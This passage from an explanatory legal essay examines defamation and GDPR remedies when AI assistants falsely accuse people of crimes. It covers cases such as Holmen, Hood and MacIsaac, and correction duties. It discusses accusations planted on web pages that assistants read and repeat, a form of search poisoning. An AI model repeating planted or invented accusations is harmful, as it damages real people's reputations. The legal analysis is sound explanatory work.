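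| "Four websites say Vorley committed insurance fraud" | Usually 1 | The same, because of the republication rule |
| "Vorley is strongly suspected of insurance fraud" | 2 | Facts that gave reasonable grounds to suspect her |
| "The regulator is looking into complaints about Vorley's billing" | 3 | Facts that gave grounds for an investigation |
| "I found no reliable evidence of fraud, only four posts with the same text" | Probably none | Probably nothing, as the answer doesn't accuse her |

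A company can't defend a planted claim by lowering it to level 2 and pointing to the complaint posts. Chase requires facts that would make a reasonable person suspicious, usually something the claimant did. Other people's allegations don't count, however many there are, so the four posts prove neither Vorley's guilt nor reasonable suspicion of it.

Level 3 is easier to defend if there is an official investigation. The House of Lords held in Lewis v Daily Telegraph (1964) that an ordinary reader doesn't infer guilt merely from a report that the police are making enquiries. Many people in the headline experiments were less careful than that reader and thought worse of a candidate after reading only a question.

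English courts also assume that the reader finishes the article. In Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), a newspaper had printed pictures of two soap opera actors' faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The text explained that a computer game had used their faces without permission. The actors lost because the court considered the pictures and text together, even though many people would have glanced only at the pictures. The Munich court gives its front-page reader more protection. A caveat in an answer's last sentence could therefore spare a company liability in London but not in Munich, which is another reason to put the correction first.

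For anything published since January 1, 2014, a claimant in England must also show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Vorley might fail this test if only one person saw the answer, unless that person was her employer.

### Canada, Ireland, Australia and China

The musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026, seeking $1.5 million. He alleges that an AI Overview confused him with someone who shares his surname and said he had been convicted of sexual offences and was on Canada's sex-offender registry. According to TechHelp, MacIsaac says he learned of this when a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts. No court has tested his claim.

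If the cancellation happened as he describes, MacIsaac can identify a reader who acted on the answer, which most claimants can't do. Canadian law also favours him, because once he proves that Google published a damaging statement about him, Google generally has to prove it true, and Canada has no equivalent of Section 230. The main dispute may be over whether Google published the statement. The Supreme Court of Canada held in Crookes v Newton (2011) that a link alone doesn't publish the page it leads to, and the High Court of Australia reached a similar conclusion about a Google search result in Google v Defteros (2022). Neither case involved a search engine that had written the accusation itself.

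AI answers have falsely accused at least two people in Australia of crimes, but apparently no court there has ruled on such a case. In 2023 Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he went to prison for bribery he had helped expose, but he didn't take the case to court. In 2025 a newspaper illustrator drew a picture for a story about the disappearance of a three-year-old girl in 1970. UTS (2026) reports that Google's AI summary then named the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected it.

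In the best-known Irish case, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft in 2024 after its MSN news site showed his picture above a story about another broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct. The story did not name the defendant, so readers had only the picture to go by.

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for an AI company in a case reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and promised compensation if the information was wrong. The court required proof that the company was at fault, and gave it credit for warning users and taking steps to improve accuracy. The user complained about bad information rather than an accusation, so the case is a limited guide to defamation, but the court gave more weight to warnings than the Munich court did.

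### Accuracy as a right

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about any identifiable living person. It requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. A person can demand correction under Article 16 or, in certain circumstances, erasure under Article 17. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data-protection authority for free or go to court.

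This route covers claims that mostly fall outside libel law. A report that Corin Haldewick, the invented rowing coach, is dead may not defame him, but it is inaccurate data about a living man. An invented quotation is inaccurate even if it makes the speaker look good. If the person really has died, the GDPR no longer applies, and a family that wants to correct a false story about the death must rely on national law. Companies can't use the GDPR either, which is why the Munich court didn't apply it.

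Complaints to data-protection authorities can be slow, as the best-known one about an AI accusation shows. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the Norwegian data-protection authority on his behalf. It asked the authority to order the output deleted and the model changed, and to impose a fine.

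No decision on the complaint appears to have been published. By the time noyb filed it, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. Searching had corrected a false claim that the model invented, but it would not have corrected one planted in the search results.

Correcting what a model learned in training is technically harder than the law seems to allow for. When a public figure asked OpenAI to correct or erase a wrong date of birth, the company said it could block the data but not correct it, and that a block would also remove other information about the person. noyb filed a complaint about this refusal in April 2024. Blocking a name can also affect other people who share it. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped answering whenever its reply would have contained certain names, including Brian Hood's. Keeping a planted page out of an assistant's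 search has neither side effect.

A website can be responsible under the GDPR even for what an anonymous attacker posts. In the Russmedia case, an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the marketplace had its own duties under the GDPR and couldn't use the EU's liability exemption for hosts to avoid them. An AI company that rewrites a planted page has a weaker claim to be a mere host than that marketplace did.

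### What the person has to prove

The closest EU ruling on search results is TU and RE v Google, from December 2022. A man who ran investment companies, and his partner, asked Google to remove links to articles that criticised the companies' business model. The website that published the articles had been accused of posting negative reports about businesses and then offering to take them down for money. Google refused because it couldn't tell whether the articles were accurate.

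The court set out a procedure for such requests:

1. The person must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, or at least that a significant part of it is.
2. They need to provide only the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, and don't need a court judgment against the website.
3. The search engine doesn't have to investigate the facts or hear both sides.
4. If the evidence is relevant and sufficient, the search engine must remove the result from searches for the person's name.
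5. If the inaccuracy isn't obvious, the search engine may refuse, and the person can turn to the authority or a court.
6. If such proceedings are under way and the search engine knows of them, it must tell users about the dispute.

When the case returned to Germany in 2023, the couple won removal of the small preview photographs but not of the articles, because it was up to them to show Google that the contents were manifestly inaccurate, and they hadn't.

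The burden is heavier for some claims than others. Haldewick can prove he is alive with a dated video and a copy of his passport. Ilse Brandvold, the invented councillor, can send the full recording of the meeting. Vorley can get an official criminal record certificate, although some countries leave minor or old convictions off it. If the complaint sites had said only that she once cheated a patient, she might have no document to disprove it. The rule therefore works better against specific lies than vague ones.

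The ruling was about links, so it only partly fits generated answers. Its high threshold makes sense where a search engine has no special knowledge of a page. But if an answer contradicts its own sources, the company can see the error without any evidence from the victim, so there is little reason to make the victim prove that the error is manifest. A faithful summary of a planted page is closer to the case the court had in mind, because the company knows no more about Vorley's past than a search engine would.

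The remedy also needs adapting for assistants. Removing a link from searches for a name leaves the page available under other queries. An assistant might retrieve the same page when someone asks for dentists in Vorley's town, and then repeat the accusation even though the user never named her. The company would have to suppress the claim itself, including reworded versions and copies on other pages. The duty to tell users about a dispute is easier to apply to assistants, because an assistant can add that Vorley denies the accusation and has asked a court to rule on it.

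The GDPR also applies to real convictions. In GC and Others v CNIL (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that even if a search engine may keep links about old criminal proceedings after a removal request, it must arrange its results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position. An assistant could do this in one sentence by mentioning any acquittal first.

### Removing lies without hiding the truth

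The case of the doctor in Aachen shows what happens without an effective remedy. He explained the error on the first day, but Google refused to act, and anyone who added the right word to a search for him could still read that he was a criminal. Most people in his position won't hire a lawyer. If the accusation is planted, they may also have to deal with every site that copied it and every assistant that reads those sites.

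Making removal easy also harms people who need the information that gets removed. In 2023, journalists working with the organisation Forbidden Stories reported on Eliminalia, a Spanish company that cleaned up its clients' reputations online, including those of people convicted of serious crimes. It used false copyright claims and passed off some of its notices as coming from EU officials. PPC Land notes that German businesses have systematically used the EU's Digital Services Act to get critical customer reviews removed. A person with a real fraud conviction has as much reason as Vorley to call the reports fake, and planted pages make that excuse more believable.

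The Munich ruling carries some of this danger. Because Google couldn't prove that the publisher ignored written enquiries, the court prohibited it from saying so, though some customers may well have had that experience. A company that faces a €250,000 fine for keeping a statement and no penalty for deleting it will usually delete it, and users who would have benefited from a true warning won't know they missed it.

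Suppressing a sentence in an AI answer does less harm than removing its source page from search results, because anyone who looks further can still find the page. That is a good reason to require less proof for suppressing the sentence than for removing the page. The difference in harm will shrink as more people read only the answer.

Article 18 of the GDPR offers a useful middle course: someone who disputes the accuracy of data can ask the company to restrict its use while it checks. An AI company could stop stating the accusation as soon as it received a specific, documented complaint, leave the source pages in the search results, and compare them with a court file or another available record. If the record confirmed the conviction, the assistant could mention it again. This would keep the assistant from repeating the accusation against Vorley during the check, and it would delay mention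 of a real fraud conviction by only a few days.
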